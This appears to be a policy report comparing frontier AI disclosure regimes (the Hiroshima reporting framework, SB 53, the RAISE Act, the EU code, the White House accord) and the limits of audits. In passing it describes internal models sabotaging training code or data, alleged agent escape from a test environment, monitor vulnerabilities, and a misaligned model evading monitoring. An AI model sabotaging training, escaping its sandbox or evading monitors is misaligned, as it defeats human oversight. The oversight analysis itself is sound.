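The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, launched a framework for organisations to report how they follow the code, partly to make their risk controls comparable. The framework has 39 questions in seven sections on risk identification, risk management and security, public reporting on AI systems, internal governance, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society.

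*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The organisations ranged from foundation model developers to telecommunications operators and consultancies, and three had fewer than ten employees.

The OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 reports in September 2025. It mainly summarised the practices that organisations reported in each of the seven areas. Companies told the OECD that they hadn't known whether to describe the whole organisation or particular AI systems, or whether to write as developers, which build AI systems, or as deployers, which use them.

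Thirteen reports covered company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. By this reference's calculation, two reports picked at random would have the same kind of scope 45 per cent of the time. The framework therefore meets the first requirement but not the second.

Even reports with the same scope are hard to compare, because organisations answer in free text. The reports ran from nine to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which companies can change or delete. Many questions ask only whether an organisation does something, so a company can say it has a privacy policy without describing its contents. Most organisations didn't clearly separate the controls they were using from those they planned. They described red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave results.

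Assessors can still compare free text if they grade it, as SaferAI does with safety frameworks, but the grades then depend on the assessors' judgement. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the Hiroshima reports. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist comparisons that would expose gaps in their practices. Yet without comparisons, the companies with the best practices gain little recognition for taking part.

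Bogen and colleagues recommend adding some fixed questions and numerical measures, separate guidance for developers and deployers, and examples of good answers. They also want organisations to state which parts of a report were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. Readers would then know which answers to trust, but no one would have to commission an audit.

### What do laws and codes make developers write?

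California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it take on specific reporting duties. The table combines a summary of SB 53 by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) with provisions of all three that Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

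| Rules | What developers write | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, all frontier developers | A report on each new or substantially modified model, with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The public |
| SB 53, large developers | A safety framework, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public |
| SB 53, large developers | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state |
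| RAISE Act | A safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use | The public |
| RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | The state, confidentially |
| EU code | Model reports, including how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | The EU's AI Office |

California and the EU also set deadlines for reporting safety incidents. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU code have between two and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

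SB 53 makes simple facts such as release dates and supported languages easy to compare, but these reveal little about safety. The more important disclosures are catastrophic-risk assessments, which developers conduct under their own safety frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Those frameworks cover different dangers and set different thresholds, so two developers could both comply and still publish results that aren't comparable.

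In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the watchdog believes this may have broken the law. If so, OpenAI could be liable because it made a specific promise, whereas a developer that had promised less would have had less to violate.

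The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for the developers subject to SB 53's stricter duties. Each has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

### Who checks the reports?

SB 53 doesn't require an outside check of what developers write. A July 2025 version of the bill, amended by a California State Assembly committee, would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong outside verification, the state may end up enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases.

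California can investigate a company after something goes wrong. In August 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, and the next month it served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued in November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment.

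These are allegations, but they concern whether a company's account of its own oversight is true, which a public benchmark can't test. A court could settle that question with evidence that outside researchers can't demand. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and covers one company, so it can't show whether other developers' test environments are any better.

Regulators may be able to compare developers even when the public can't. California makes developers publish their model reports, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that similar disclosures under the EU's AI Act go directly to regulators. The EU's AI Office could therefore see details that companies would not publish. Companies would still need to use the same definitions, and outsiders would have to trust the office's conclusions.

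The same problem affects a voluntary federal process in the United States. A June 2026 executive order led to a framework for government review of frontier models, but the administration kept it confidential. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. Even if officials used the same test on every developer, outsiders could not judge whether the test was good.

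A single national law could spare developers from answering different questions in different states. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. But if Congress copied SB 53's reliance on frameworks that developers write themselves, the reports would still be hard to compare.

### What should developers disclose about internal use?

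Internal deployment is hard for outsiders to assess because they can't test a model that only the company's staff can use. It also carries its own risks, since a model with access to training systems could insert flaws into code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the EU code both cover internal use without specifying what information developers should disclose about it.

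In April 2026 they proposed a list of disclosures in four categories, with a summary for the public and more detail for regulators or trusted evaluators:

| Category | For the public | For regulators or trusted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on a few public benchmarks | Detailed figures on computing power; links to public models, if too sensitive to publish at once |
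| Usage | Kinds of task, such as coding or producing training data | The specific training systems involved; how long models work without human direction |
| Protections | General methods of training and monitoring | How particular monitors work and the weaknesses found in them |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; how staff report concerns | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. A fixed schedule matters because a company may use a model internally for months without releasing it, and a system card would come too late.

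Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four disclosures: which worrying behaviours a developer monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models are more capable than its public ones, what protections are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These would reveal a good deal about a company, but only the last is a number, so assessors would have to grade the rest.

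Common rules would also need an agreed definition of internal use. Charnock and colleagues include any model used for sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, even if the public can use it too. Other researchers include only models that are exclusively for internal use. A developer that used its public model to write training code would have to report that use only under the first definition.

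Units can matter just as much. One proposed disclosure is the share of a company's internal AI use that goes to these models, which a developer could measure in computing power or in tokens. Suppose internally deployed models produce 30 per cent of the tokens but need five times as much computing power per token as the other models. Their share of computing power is then:

(0.30 × 5) ÷ (0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 1) = 68 per cent

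Two identical developers could report 30 and 68 per cent, and both would be right.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use a false statement against the developer. That risk may deter outright lies about something likely to come out, but it is a weaker deterrent against omitting a failure that only a few employees know about.

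### The White House accord

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, though the terms are vague. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks these controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

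The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are due to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By that date, the White House says, they will also "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance (quoted by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

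The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The first board meeting could also come before anyone has tested the controls, because the auditors, as Stan notes, have no deadline for finishing their work.

The safety commitments that major AI developers reached with the White House are voluntary, and the White House has announced no means of enforcing them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called them "morally binding". The White House set up no monitoring for its 2023 commitments either.

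Auditors could see much more than the researchers who later checked those commitments from public documents. But the auditors report to a board committee, and none of the four layers includes publication. Each company could also set its own minimum standards. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would improve comparability more than six separate audits would.

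### What could an auditor check?

An auditor with access to a company's records could confirm that a control exists, even if the company has never disclosed it, or that it is missing, which is rarely clear from public documents. This would remove much of the uncertainty about the protection of model weights.

Suppose a developer says that only approved staff can copy its model weights. An auditor could take a random sample from the access log and check each entry against the list of approved staff. If 1 per cent of the entries were unauthorised, the chance that a sample of n entries would include at least one of them is about:

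1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

This comes to 39 per cent for 50 entries and 95 per cent for 299. The calculation assumes that the log is complete and that the auditor draws the sample. If the company chose the 299 entries, a clean result would show very little.

Auditors can also test controls directly, which can expose flaws that a company's description of those controls would not reveal. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

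Access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord for not defining who can act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that assesses controls it helped design. Without these definitions, two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and have someone independent review the quality of their work.

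Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules. Another auditor, who has a similar interest, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The problem is still obvious, because without a minimum standard a company has reason to choose an auditor that is cheap and undemanding.

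Auditors also need the right to publish. Desai says they should be free to report unfavourable findings and that reports should state their scope and limits, so that customers don't mistake a narrow check for approval of the whole system. A reasonable rule would let a company remove details that could help an attacker, but not the auditor's conclusion, the list of what the auditor examined or any mention of what the auditor requested but didn't receive.

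Even an honest and thorough audit wouldn't make developers comparable if it checked each one against its own promises, as California's draft would have done. Suppose developer E promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities once a year and does so. Developer F promises to test every three months but misses one of the four tests. E passes its audit and F fails, although F tested three times as often.

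A better approach is for one assessor to examine several developers. A single assessor can ask every company the same questions and notice when two of them use a word differently. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR has carried out the first such assessment. It examined the risk from internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all let it use their most capable in-house models. But participation was voluntary, and the assessment covered only one kind of risk at four companies.

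### The case against uniform rules

The most serious objection to common rules is that they could make developers reveal too much. A description of how a company monitors its AI agents could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade that monitoring. Competitors could infer from figures on computing power that a company was speeding up its AI research, and might speed up their own in response. Sending sensitive details only to regulators reduces these risks, but regulators would then have to protect every developer's secrets.

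Disclosure rules could also lead companies to examine their own practices less closely, because they would have to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues cite this concern from METR. Confidential audits would help, because staff may speak more openly to an auditor who won't name them or publish every weakness. But the public would learn less, so finding problems conflicts with making developers comparable.

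Reporting costs money too, and small companies have fewer staff to do it. In the Hiroshima reports, smaller developers often described their technical tests in detail but wrote little about governance. Desai warns that smaller firms might not be able to afford audits. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal use to come at the start, since developers could later reuse material from system cards and reports to regulators, but they didn't estimate the cost. Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which already produce much of this material.

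Uniform rules may also lead companies to meet requirements without improving safety. If every developer had to report what share of code changes a person reviews, a company could reach 100 per cent by giving reviewers ten seconds per change. Companies may also do only what the rules require. Regulators could entrench the wrong questions and draw effort away from better ones.

Some questions don't apply to every company, and forcing those companies to answer them would add nothing. TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections of the Hiroshima questionnaire as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

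These objections are stronger against a long uniform rulebook than against a short list of facts that every frontier developer could report in the same way. The list might include how many people can copy the weights of the most capable model, how many days outside testers had with it before staff began to use it widely, and whether an auditor confirmed each answer. Developers could still explain in free text why their figures differed. Regulators could replace questions that companies had learned to game, as long as they kept enough old ones to track changes over time.
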